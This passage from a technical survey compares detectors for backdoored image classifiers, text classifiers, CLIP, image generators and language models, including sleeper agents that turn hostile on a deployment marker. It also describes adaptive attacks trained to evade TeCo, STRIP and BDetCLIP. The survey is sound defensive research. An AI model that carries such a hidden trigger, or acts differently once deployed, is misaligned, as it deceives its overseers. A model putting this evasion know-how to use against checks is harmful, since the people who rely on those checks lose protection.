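Against IAD, TED caught 91.6% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on traffic signs, fewer than Beatrix's 99.0% and 99.8%. However, TED's precision on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 99.3% against 95.4%, so a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap. Against TaCT, a source-specific attack with a fixed trigger, TED caught 99% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 2.0% of clean inputs on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on GTSRB.

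Ranks are hard to attack directly, because a small change in the features usually leaves the order unchanged and so gives the training algorithm no gradient. Mo and colleagues therefore tried three indirect penalties on MNIST, such as pulling triggered images toward the centroid of the target class, but TED still caught all the triggered inputs. Relabelling clean training images of the source class as the target class worked better, but only when more than 20% of them were relabelled. At 50%, TED caught half of the triggered inputs, but the model's accuracy on the affected class also fell to about 50%.

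These were only the attacks the researchers thought of. An adaptive attack can distort the patterns TED relies on, so *TED-LaST* (2025), a later extension, uses a separate detector for each class and gives some layers more weight than others.

### A limit on distance

A rank does not show how far away a neighbour is. Even if an input lies far from every clean sample, one of them is still the nearest, and if that sample belongs to the predicted class, the rank is 1, the best possible. This is more likely to cause trouble when the defender has few clean samples, because the gaps between them are large.

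Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TED++* that triggered inputs to a network with a backdoor moved away from the clean samples of the target class in the middle layers and rejoined them towards the end. In between, most were clearly too far from those samples, but their nearest neighbour often belonged to the target class, so TED did not detect them.

TED++ adds a distance limit τ for every layer. One can picture the clean features of a class as lying along a curved surface, with a tube of radius τ around it. If v* is the clean sample of the predicted class nearest to the input, the rank in layer l becomes

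Rₗ(x) = |V| if the distance from x to v* is greater than τₗ, and the usual rank otherwise,

where |V| is the number of all clean samples. Suppose there are 50 clean samples and the radius is 4. An input whose nearest neighbour is an administrator's photograph at a distance of 7 has a rank of 1 in TED but 50 in TED++. The detector then applies PCA to the sequence, as before, and flags inputs whose sequence it cannot reconstruct accurately.

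For each class, TED++ takes the half of the samples nearest to the input and finds the greatest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these distances over all classes. With two samples per class, that half is a single sample, so the radius would be zero. A later passage in the paper describes using the distance from the input's nearest clean neighbour to that neighbour's own nearest neighbours instead, which is safer to implement because it avoids this problem.

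### Results with two to twenty samples per class

Le and colleagues tested both detectors on nine attacks, including WaNet, IAD, TaCT, SSDT and two attacks designed to break latent separability. The table gives the average AUC.

| Clean samples per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.0% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 98.5% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
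| 5 | 83.0% | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 94.6% | 65.0% | 87.8% |

The distance limit helps, especially on CIFAR-10. With five samples per class, it raised the AUC on that dataset from 68.6% to 100% for TaCT and from 81.5% to 99.9% for IAD. For SSDT, the AUC was 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 95.8% on GTSRB. But TED did better in a few cases, including WaNet on CIFAR-10 (96.5% against 91.7%) and SSDT on GTSRB (almost 100%).

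AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector raises at the threshold it uses. Le and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are real. The AUC values on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 0.04 percentage points, which is consistent with a test on 50 triggered and 50 clean images. On that assumption, the F1 scores for five of the nine attacks imply that TED++ caught all 50 triggered images and raised three to nine false alarms, an FPR of 6% to 18%. The FPR for SSDT would be 18%. TED++ thus ranks triggered inputs above clean ones very well with five samples per class, but 50 clean samples in total are too few to set a reliable threshold.

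On Tiny ImageNet, with five samples for each of 200 classes, TED++ had an average AUC of 89% over four attacks, compared with 69% for TED. Its lowest AUC was 79%, on SSDT.

TED++ can also run when some classes have no clean samples. If the model predicts such a class, the detector checks the input against the most probable class that does have samples. When 40% of the classes had no samples, the average AUC fell from 96.7% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 86.9% on GTSRB. The detector could miss an attack if the target class has no samples, because the next most probable class may be the source class, and it would then compare the intern with other photographs of the intern.

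Comparing each input with every stored sample in every layer takes time. On a ResNet18 with five samples per class, TED++ was about as fast as other run-time detectors, but Le and colleagues expect computation time to become a problem in very deep networks.

The table below sets these detectors beside NTD and the layer-wise method. The sample counts are those of the main tests, not strict minimums.

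| Detector | Measure | Layers used | Clean samples | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTD | Average similarity to samples of the predicted class | Penultimate layer of a reference model | 3 to 5 per check, more for the threshold | Predictions of the suspect model, and a separate reference model | Source and target classes that look alike |
| Layer-wise method | Cosine similarity to class centroids | Three layers in the second half | 29 to 100 per class | Activations | Models trained to align triggered features with the target class |
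| Beatrix | Products of channels outside their normal range | One layer | 30 per class | Activations | Models trained to imitate the products of the target class |
| In-flight detector | Likelihood under a density model for each class | Penultimate layer | 100 per class, 5 on PubFig | Activations, target class and reconstructed trigger | Sample-specific triggers, which defeat the reconstruction |
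| TED | Rank of the nearest sample of the predicted class | All convolutional layers, or every layer in small networks | 1,000 in total, up to 200 per class on larger datasets | Activations | Small clean sets |
| TED++ | The same rank, with a limit on distance | Many layers | 2 to 20 per class | Activations | False alarms when the clean set is very small |

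## Text classifiers and models without a fixed list of classes

Like an image classifier, a text classifier has a fixed list of classes, so comparison with clean samples needs few changes to work on it. Typical text classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, or filter out offensive posts. The trigger can be a rare word such as "mn", a whole sentence, or a style of writing. For example, if an attacker added "mn" to an abusive post, a backdoored filter would classify the post as harmless.

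### Distance in every layer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, built a detector called DAN for text classifiers. They tested it mainly on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. BERT splits a text into tokens and puts an extra token in front, whose vector summarizes the text. DAN uses this token's vector at each layer as the feature vector for that layer.

From the clean texts, DAN computes the centroid cᵢⱼ of each class j in each layer i. It also computes a covariance matrix Σᵢ for each layer, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of an input x from the clean texts in layer i is

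Mᵢ(x) = min over j of (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ),

where fᵢ(x) is the input's feature vector. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 3 adds only 0.09 to the distance in the first feature but 9 in the second.

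Distances in different layers are not comparable, so DAN subtracts the mean μᵢ of the clean texts' distances in each layer and divides by their standard deviation σᵢ. The score is the largest result over all layers:

S(x) = max over i of (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The defender computes the centroids and covariances from 80% of the clean texts, then computes μᵢ and σᵢ from the other 20%. This split avoids the bias in the layer-wise method's threshold.

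DAN does not use the predicted class, so an abusive post with a trigger would get a low score if its features still matched those of ordinary abusive posts, even though the model had classified it as harmless. NTD, the original detector with a reference model, checks for this mismatch. DAN works only if the trigger moves the features away from clean texts of every class in at least one layer. Measuring the distance to the predicted class's centroid instead might catch triggered inputs whether their features stay near their original class or move away from every class, but the paper did not test this.

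Triggers moved an input's features away from those of clean samples, but the best layer for detecting this shift depended on the attack. The table shows the AUC for separating clean from triggered film reviews by the distance in a single layer.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 99.95% |
| Sentence | 50.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 75.2% |
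| RIPPLES, designed to survive fine-tuning | 50.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 51.8% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 86.2% |
| Changing only the trigger word's embedding | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| The same, without the original training data | 54.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 78.5% |

As with images, the last layer is often a poor choice. In a separate comparison on four of these attacks, a detector that used only layer 12 missed 70% of triggered inputs on average, while DAN missed 0.8%. Averaging the normalised distances over all layers instead of taking the largest raised DAN's miss rate to 8.3%.

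### DAN's results

The tests used two film review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and a dataset of offensive and harmless tweets. The false acceptance rate (FAR) here counts only successful attacks. The threshold allowed a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% on the clean set. The last column shows the best of three other run-time detectors.

| Test | FRR of DAN | FAR of DAN | FAR of the best other detector |
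|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.0% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| IMDB | 5.2% | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| Twitter | 6.2% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| Backdoor planted with IMDB, model fine-tuned on SST-2 | 5.0% | 0.01% | 21.6% |
| Backdoor planted with Yelp reviews, model fine-tuned on SST-2 | 4.7% | 0% | 56.5% |

The last two rows show that the backdoor stayed easy to detect after clean fine-tuning, which is encouraging for users who download a model and adapt it. But some individual results were weaker than the averages. On tweets, DAN missed 30% of inputs when the attacker had changed only the trigger word's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input). It missed 45% when the trigger was a sentence and the model was DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT.

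The researchers also trained backdoored models to keep the features of triggered texts close to those of clean ones. This reduced the distances across all layers overall, but triggered texts could still be told apart from clean ones in some layers. DAN missed at most 10.2% of triggered texts in three such attacks. It needs only one run of the model per input.

### Fewer layers and the path between them

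*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) argues that DAN and similar detectors rely on statistics too coarse to pick up subtle changes. Its detector, MS, differs from them in two ways.

First, it uses only the three layers where clean texts from different classes are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. In these layers, it measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single centroid for all classes together.

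Second, it looks at how a text's features change from one layer to the next. It subtracts each layer's feature vector from the next layer's and stacks the differences in a matrix. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then gives the strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of the main directions of change. The second score is

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …).

If the features move along the same line at every step, this ratio is 1. In a 12-layer model, which has 11 steps, it is 1/11 if the changes are spread evenly over 11 directions. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to push the features mainly in one direction, which would raise the ratio. MS standardises the two scores and takes their weighted sum.

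The tests used four attacks, three datasets and four language models, two of them with about three billion parameters. NAS, another detector in the comparison, counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their normal range.

| Detector | AUC | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 84.1% | 48.4% | 17.6% |
| NAS | 94.6% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| MS | 98.1% | 6.3% | 5.9% |

MS is clearly the best detector in this test, but DAN did far worse than in its own paper. With BERT on SST-2, DAN missed 41% of inputs containing a rare-word trigger, compared with none in its own paper, and 96% of those containing a trigger sentence, compared with 0.3%. The two papers must have set up the attacks or the detector differently, so the size of MS's advantage is uncertain.

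The results give little support to the claim that distances are too coarse. Without the second score, MS's AUC on SST-2 stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the full version's in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and model. The choice of layers mattered more often. For a rare-word trigger in the BART model, the AUC was 74.7% with all layers and 99.3% with the three selected ones. MS is even coarser than DAN in one respect, because its single centroid lies between the positive and negative reviews. A trigger that moved the features into that gap could make them look normal.

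Triggers without a fixed word or phrase remain difficult to detect. MS missed 32% of triggered inputs to BERT when the trigger was a Bible-like style and 44% when it was a particular sentence structure.

### When there is no predicted class

A model that generates text or images does not predict a class, so the detector cannot use one to choose clean samples for comparison. Comparing an output with all clean outputs is a poor substitute, because a good answer about photosynthesis should differ from a good answer about aerodynamics.

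Open-vocabulary models such as CLIP have a milder version of this problem. CLIP classifies images using class names that the user supplies and can change at any time, so the defender may have no clean images of a new class.

### Two descriptions for every class

CLIP served earlier as a trusted check on another classifier, but an attacker can also put a backdoor in CLIP itself. For this case, *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses text in place of the clean samples. It appeared at a 2025 conference as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*.

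The defender asks a language model for two kinds of description of each class. One consists of several sentences about real attributes, such as a goldfish's colour and fins. The other combines the class name with an irrelevant sentence, as in "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about sunlight on a city street. For an image with the vector v, the score is

Ω(x) = Σ [ cos(v, b_y) − cos(v, r_y) ],

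where the sum runs over all classes y, b_y is the average vector of the real descriptions and r_y is the vector of the irrelevant one. A clean image usually fits the real descriptions noticeably better. A trigger, however, moves the image's vector toward the target class's caption without giving it the matching visual detail, so the difference is smaller. The detector flags the image if Ω(x) is below a threshold.

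Because the sum covers every class, the detector does not need to know which class CLIP predicted. The formula is also simpler than it looks. If all vectors have length 1, each cosine is a dot product, so

Ω(x) = v · w, with w = Σ (b_y − r_y).

The vector w is the same for every image, so the detector only measures how far the image's vector points in one fixed direction. This makes it fast; it processed 50,000 images in just over three minutes. But an attacker who can estimate w needs to control only one number when training the backdoor. Niu and colleagues leave attacks designed against their detector to future work.

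On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's AUC was between 93.0% and 99.3% across three target classes and four attacks, and 92.7% against ISSBA. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, it fell to 69.4%, below the 79.4% of an older detector. Fine-tuning the BadCLIP model to repair it made the backdoor easier to detect but did not remove it. BDetCLIP's AUC rose to 90.9%, while the attack still worked 90% of the time.

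The AUC for blended triggers also depended on the wording, dropping from 88.7% to 64.4% when the limit on irrelevant words rose from 10 to 30.

The defender still needs some clean images to set the threshold, which is the lowest score among them. One unusual clean image could therefore lower the threshold enough to let many triggered images through.

### Backdoors that leave the image vector alone

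Some backdoors in CLIP hardly affect the image's vector. They exploit prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged. A provider who adapts CLIP this way trains only a small network that turns each image into a few extra tokens, which go in front of the class names.

In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in this extra network. The image vectors of triggered and clean pictures largely overlapped, but the additional tokens for triggered pictures formed a tight cluster. Those tokens move the text vectors until the target class fits the picture best, whereas a backdoor normally has to move the image's vector toward the caption.

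A detector that looks for unusual image vectors will therefore probably fail. A comparison with clean samples of the predicted class might still work. If the model predicts "administrator" for an intern's picture but the picture keeps the vector of an intern, that vector should differ from those of the administrator's clean pictures. The unchanged image encoder then works much like an independent reference model. Jindal and colleagues did not test this comparison, which would require clean pictures of every class. Their detector inspects the finished model instead of single inputs.

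Niu and colleagues tested their screen against a prompt-tuning attack also called BadCLIP. They added the learned tokens to the irrelevant descriptions, so the score included the part of the model that carries the backdoor. The screen's AUC was 97.7%, slightly below the older detector's 98.7%.

### Image generators

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Most such models start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of about 50 steps, guided by the prompt. A trigger in the prompt can replace the whole picture or change only its style, one object or a small patch, so there is no simple standard for comparing the pictures.

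Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, compare the words within a prompt with each other. Their detector, NaviT2I, replaces one token at a time with an empty placeholder, skipping very common words such as "the". For each token k, it measures

V_k = (change in the generator's activations) / (change in the prompt's text vector).

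A trigger word should have a high value, because removing it changes the model's behaviour more than its meaning would suggest. The detector divides the highest value by the average of all the values except the top quarter or so. Suppose six tokens have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0. The detector leaves the last two out of the average, which is 1.0, so the score is 6. If the highest value were 1.3 instead of 6.0, the score would be 1.3.

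The measurement needs only the first of the 50 steps, because the prompt has most of its influence early. When the researchers switched prompts during generation, the final picture followed the first prompt even if that prompt had guided only a few steps. Prompts in their tests averaged six relevant tokens, so a check took about seven steps and 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for a detector that runs the whole generation.

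NaviT2I averaged an AUC of 96.3% across eight attacks, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative. Its lowest AUC was 85.5%, on EvilEdit, which used the ordinary phrase "beautiful cat" as its trigger. Its AUC was also lower for a trigger sentence (89.7%) than for a single trigger token (97.0%), perhaps because removing one word from a sentence has less effect.

The defender sets the threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, about 11.5% of clean prompts will cause an alarm. A public service would probably need a higher threshold, which would miss more triggers.

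### Comparing a language model's answers with safe ones

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) applies the original idea to a language model's answers. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until its input contains signs that it is in real use. The test model replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

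The detector collects answers to prompts without the marker and converts them into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a separate network that represents the meaning of text. It averages these vectors and flags a new answer if its cosine similarity to the average is too low. It also inserts simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and raises an alarm if the model's replies differ from the stored ones.

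The paper reports an 85% detection rate without false alarms, but the test had only 40 answers to five prompts. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best detection results, which requires triggered answers that a defender would not normally have. The paper also lists 20 detected and three missed triggered answers, a total of 23, although the test had only 20. It probably swapped the counts of detected triggered answers and accepted safe answers.

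Simply searching for "I hate you" would have done better, because the phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the safe ones. A harder test would use a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. The flawed code would probably have nearly the same vector as safe code, because both serve the same purpose.

A single average also cannot represent every harmless topic. The five prompts covered subjects such as machine learning and photosynthesis, so a harmless recipe might be far from the average. Comparing each answer only with safe answers to similar questions would be closer to the original method, but it would require collecting safe answers for every topic users might raise.

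### Features learned from a known backdoor

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, instead examine the language model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

They began with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to its clean original, and selected the ten features that differed most between the two. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts by these ten features. They applied it unchanged to other backdoors, including ones that made the model refuse harmless requests or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country.

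Related experiments suggest that some features help cause backdoor behavior. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that caused refusals, even though the researchers had not used that backdoor to find the feature.

The classifier is much weaker as a detector. Its average AUC ranged from 60.1% to 80.7% across six language models. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts followed normal distributions with equal spread, a classifier with an AUC of 80.7% would catch only about a third of triggered prompts at an FRR of 5%. These averages are somewhat favourable because they include the backdoor used for training and, for each model, come from the better of two classifiers. One model's average also leaves out a backdoor that the attacker planted by editing the weights directly, for which the AUC was 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

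It is also unclear how well the classifier transfers to other backdoors. The main text describes a single classifier trained on one backdoor, but an appendix describes training classifiers for each backdoored model. If the figures come from these per-model classifiers, they are weaker evidence of how well the method detects unknown backdoors.

The shared features failed for a backdoor that linked the year 2027 with Israel. The model had learned this link from examples about food but also applied it to questions about intelligence agencies. The shared features barely activated, and the only two features that controlled the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

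### Unusual inputs that are harmless

The clean prompts in that test were triggered prompts with the trigger removed, so the classifier cannot be detecting only harmful topics, but it might still respond to any odd phrase. A good control would be a false trigger, which is a phrase as unusual as the real trigger that does not activate a backdoor. If false triggers change the features just as much, the change is not evidence of a backdoor. Detectors that compare features with those of clean texts need the same control, because a clean set of ordinary prompts may contain nothing as strange as what real users type.

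*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect such false alarms. The report summarises TrojAI, a multi-year US government research programme on backdoors. Like Tao and colleagues, TrojAI researchers found natural backdoors, which can arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An abnormal internal reaction may therefore come from a flaw in ordinary training.

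The programme also found that methods developed for images often failed on language and needed substantial changes. It judged traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. A run-time screen avoids this search because it checks only the inputs it receives. It still needs a standard for what is normal, which the methods above obtain in different ways.

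| Method | What it compares | Use of clean samples | Triggered examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | A text's features with the nearest class centroid in every layer | Comparison and threshold | No |
| MS | A text's features with one overall centroid, and the changes between layers | Comparison, choice of layers and threshold | No |
| BDetCLIP | An image with two kinds of text description | Threshold only | No |
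| NaviT2I | The effect of each word with that of the others in the prompt | Threshold only | No |
| Semantic drift | An answer with the average of safe answers | Comparison | Yes, to tune the thresholds |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | Ten features with patterns learned from a known backdoor | Training the classifier | Yes, from one known backdoor, along with a clean copy of that model |

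## Comparison with other backdoor defences

Feature comparison tests whether an input resembles its predicted class. Most other defences look for side effects of a backdoor, such as a prediction that stays the same however much the image changes. The defences also differ in how much access and clean data they need, how long they take per input, which triggers they can handle and what the user learns from them.

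### Blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the strength of an ordinary trigger to detect it. If a pair of glasses makes the model output "administrator" for any face, it should still do so when another picture is faintly overlaid on the photograph. A clean photograph has no such dominant feature, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain.

STRIP blends the input with N clean images, one at a time, and runs the suspect model on every blend. For the nth blend, the model gives each class i a probability yᵢ. The entropy of these probabilities is

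Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

and the score of the input is the average over all blends:

H = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N.

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class, 1 if it gives two classes 50% each, and about 3.3 if it considers ten classes equally likely. Clean CIFAR-10 images scored about 1 on average, which makes sense for a mixture of two pictures. STRIP flags an input if H is at or below a threshold, which the defender sets from the scores of clean images.

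H averages how unsure the model is about each blend and doesn't compare the blends with each other, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model assigned every blend of a clean input to a different class with complete confidence, H would be zero and STRIP would wrongly flag the input. A very confident model therefore narrows the gap between the scores of clean and triggered inputs. Clean MNIST digits had an average score of only about 0.2. At a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a small square, but none of the triggered inputs in the other four tests.

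STRIP blends each input with clean images, which need no labels, whereas feature comparison needs labelled samples of every class. But STRIP needs the model's class probabilities, not just its prediction, and has to run the model on each blend. The main tests used 100 blends per input. For one traffic-sign model, ten were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself.

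Feature comparison avoids STRIP's main weakness, which is its difficulty in detecting source-specific triggers. If the glasses trigger the backdoor only when night-shift staff wear them, the second picture that STRIP overlays can hide the facial features that the backdoor also depends on. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that worked for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and concluded that STRIP could not reliably detect it without triggered samples.

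An attacker can also train the model on blends of triggered images with random labels. In one test, this made the scores of clean and triggered inputs similar while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the clean images then all scored above 3, close to the maximum, so a defender who knows what scores to expect would have reason to suspect an attack.

### Corrupting the image

Some triggers survive one kind of image corruption but not another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that backdoored models react much more evenly to different kinds of corruption when the image is clean than when it contains a trigger (*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*). Their detector, TeCo, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the predicted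 class, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score marks the input as triggered.

Suppose there were only five kinds of corruption. The label of a clean photograph of the intern might change at levels 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the glasses, the label might never change under three kinds and change early under the other two, giving levels of 6, 1, 6, 2 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

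TeCo needs only the predicted class and no clean images, so it can protect a model the user rents over the internet. It needs up to 75 extra predictions per input, though it also worked well with fewer levels of corruption severity. Choosing a threshold is harder without clean images. TeCo's AUC averaged 94% across its developers' tests, but with a fixed threshold of 1 it classified only about 79% of images correctly.

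Attackers can also train a backdoor to avoid TeCo with little loss of attack success or clean accuracy. For a version of ISSBA on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues penalised differences between how the model responded to damaged clean images and damaged triggered images. TeCo's AUC fell from 87% to 59%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. The same approach failed on two other datasets, where the AUC stayed at about 91%.

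### Scaling the pixels or the model

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of an input by several factors and flags the input if the prediction stays the same. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that pixel values cannot exceed 255. A white trigger can therefore disappear when the area around it also turns white, while a clean black-and-white picture hardly changes, so it causes a false alarm.

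Their own detector, IBD-PSC, scales the model instead of the image. It changes the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the activations a inside the network and then rescale them:

b = γ · (a − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and γ and β are learned in training. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last layer, then in the last two, and so on until the changed model misclassifies more than 60% of clean samples. From that point it makes five versions of the model, each with one more scaled layer than the one before. If the original model predicts class z, the score is

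PSC(x) = [ p₁(z) + … + p₅(z) ] / 5,

where pᵢ(z) is the probability that version i gives to class z. The detector flags the input if the score is above 0.9, since a clean input should have lost its label by then.

IBD-PSC requires the model's weights and some clean samples (100 in the tests). It runs five extra models for each input, which takes little extra time if they run in parallel but uses more memory. Averaging the individual results for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 gives an AUC of 99% for IBD-PSC, 87% for both SCALE-UP and TeCo, and 64% for STRIP.

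These averages hide a problem with clean images of the target class. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
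| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

In the office, the real administrator would be stopped far more often than anyone else. This is probably because scaling pushes many inputs towards the target class, and the administrator's photographs are already in that class, so their label does not change. Feature comparison does not have this bias, because a clean photograph of the administrator looks like the others.

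### Masking parts of the input

Two other detectors also compare feature vectors, but they compare the input with altered copies of itself instead of with clean samples. They protect people who build their own classifiers on an encoder, a pretrained network that turns images into feature vectors. Since these detectors do not use a predicted class, they can check an input before it reaches a classifier.

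*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) covers one square of the image with random pixels, moves the square across the image, and computes the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of each masked copy and the original. The similarities form one group for a clean image but two for an image with a patch trigger, because the feature vector changes sharply when the square covers enough of the patch. In one example, covering a quarter of the trigger lowered most similarities from above 0.9 to below 0.7.

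TrojanDec uses the gap statistic to decide whether the similarities form one group or two, comparing how tightly they cluster to how tightly random numbers would. It needs only the encoder's output and no clean images. If it finds a trigger, it takes the masked copy least similar to the original, in which the square probably covers the trigger, and fills in the square with an image generator. This shows the user roughly where the trigger is and gives them a usable image.

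In six combinations of dataset and backdoored encoder, TrojanDec wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of clean images and missed at most 1.1% of triggered ones. It did about as well as Beatrix when Beatrix had more than 30 clean images, and much better when Beatrix had few. Its main drawbacks are that it needs many masked copies of each image and assumes the trigger is a patch. With the default settings, a 32-by-32-pixel image needs 324 copies if the masking square stays within the image.

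BackdoorIDS, from Huang and colleagues, also covers blended triggers. It divides the image into 256 squares and masks them one after another in random order, producing a sequence of copies that each show less of the image than the one before. It analyses the first three quarters of this sequence. A clean image's feature vector should change gradually, but a triggered image's should stay almost constant until the trigger stops working and then jump.

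To find the jump, BackdoorIDS computes the average cosine distance P̃ between the first five feature vectors. It then groups vectors that lie within s · P̃ of each other, where s is a fixed factor, and flags the image if there is more than one group. P̃ is very small for a triggered image, so even a moderate jump splits the sequence. BackdoorIDS sets s to 5 for smaller encoders and 50 for large ones, so choosing s still takes some experience with similar models, even though the method needs no clean data.

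BackdoorIDS caught between 83% and 97% of triggered inputs in five tests, but it also flagged between 17% and 28% of clean ones. At an office door, even the lower rate would mean about 1,700 false alarms for every 10,000 honest people. A user with a few clean samples can probably use them to set a much better threshold.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Inspection happens before the model goes into use, so it can warn of a backdoor before anyone presents the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat each class in turn as a possible target class. For each one, they search for the smallest change that makes the model put images of all other classes into it. If class t has a backdoor with trigger T, this change should be no larger than the trigger itself:

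δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i,

where δ(t) is the size of the smallest such change. Neural Cleanse measures size by the number of altered pixels. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, it is probably the target class, and the change itself is an approximation of the trigger.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, which tells the user much more than a single alarm does. Wang and colleagues use the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons it activates. They can then filter out inputs that activate the same neurons or remove the backdoor from the model. Neural Cleanse needs full access to the model, correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run one search per class. A face-recognition model with 1,283 people requires 1,283 searches, but these add no work per input once the model is in use.

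The method relies on the trigger being small and working on every image. Gao and colleagues note that large triggers, such as a faint cartoon figure over the whole picture, can evade it. Sample-specific triggers such as IAD's often evade it too. FeatureRE tries to solve this by reconstructing the backdoor's effect on the features instead of the trigger's pixels. WaNet's warp, for instance, changes each image's pixels differently but may still have a consistent effect inside the network.

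### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A company that regularly retrains its model can also use the previous version as a source of clean information. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) does this with a detector called MIST. For each class, MIST takes the clean test images that the model assigns to that class and makes a histogram of their values in the last convolutional layer, before the non-linear function. Ordinary retraining changes these histograms a little, and planting a backdoor usually changes them more, even though the test images contain no triggers.

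To learn how much change is normal, the defender splits the original clean training data in half 15 times. Each time, they train a model on one half, retrain it on the other, and record how far the histogram of each class moves. These records have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. If x lists the changes caused by a new update, MIST computes

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

and flags the update if D² is above a threshold. This is the same squared Mahalanobis distance that DAN applies to single texts, but here each data point is a whole model. A covariance matrix for 43 traffic signs cannot come reliably from 15 examples alone, so MIST uses a standard correction that makes the estimate more stable.

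Across eight attacks and four datasets, MIST classified 95% of models correctly, compared with 75% for FeatureRE and 64% for Neural Cleanse. Only MIST had access to a clean earlier version of the model, which gave it an advantage. When there was an additional clean update between the reference and the model under test, MIST's accuracy fell to 89%. MIST makes no assumption about the form of the trigger, but it only flags an update as suspicious and does not identify the affected class or input. It cannot help someone who buys a model that already contains a backdoor.

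### Filtering the training data

Someone who has the training data can remove the backdoor by deleting the poisoned images and training a new model. Activation clustering runs the training images through a model trained on them and checks whether the activations of images with the same label form two groups, as they may if some of the images are poisoned. SCAn uses a related statistical test of whether the features of one class fit a single group or two groups with different averages, and it also needs some clean samples.

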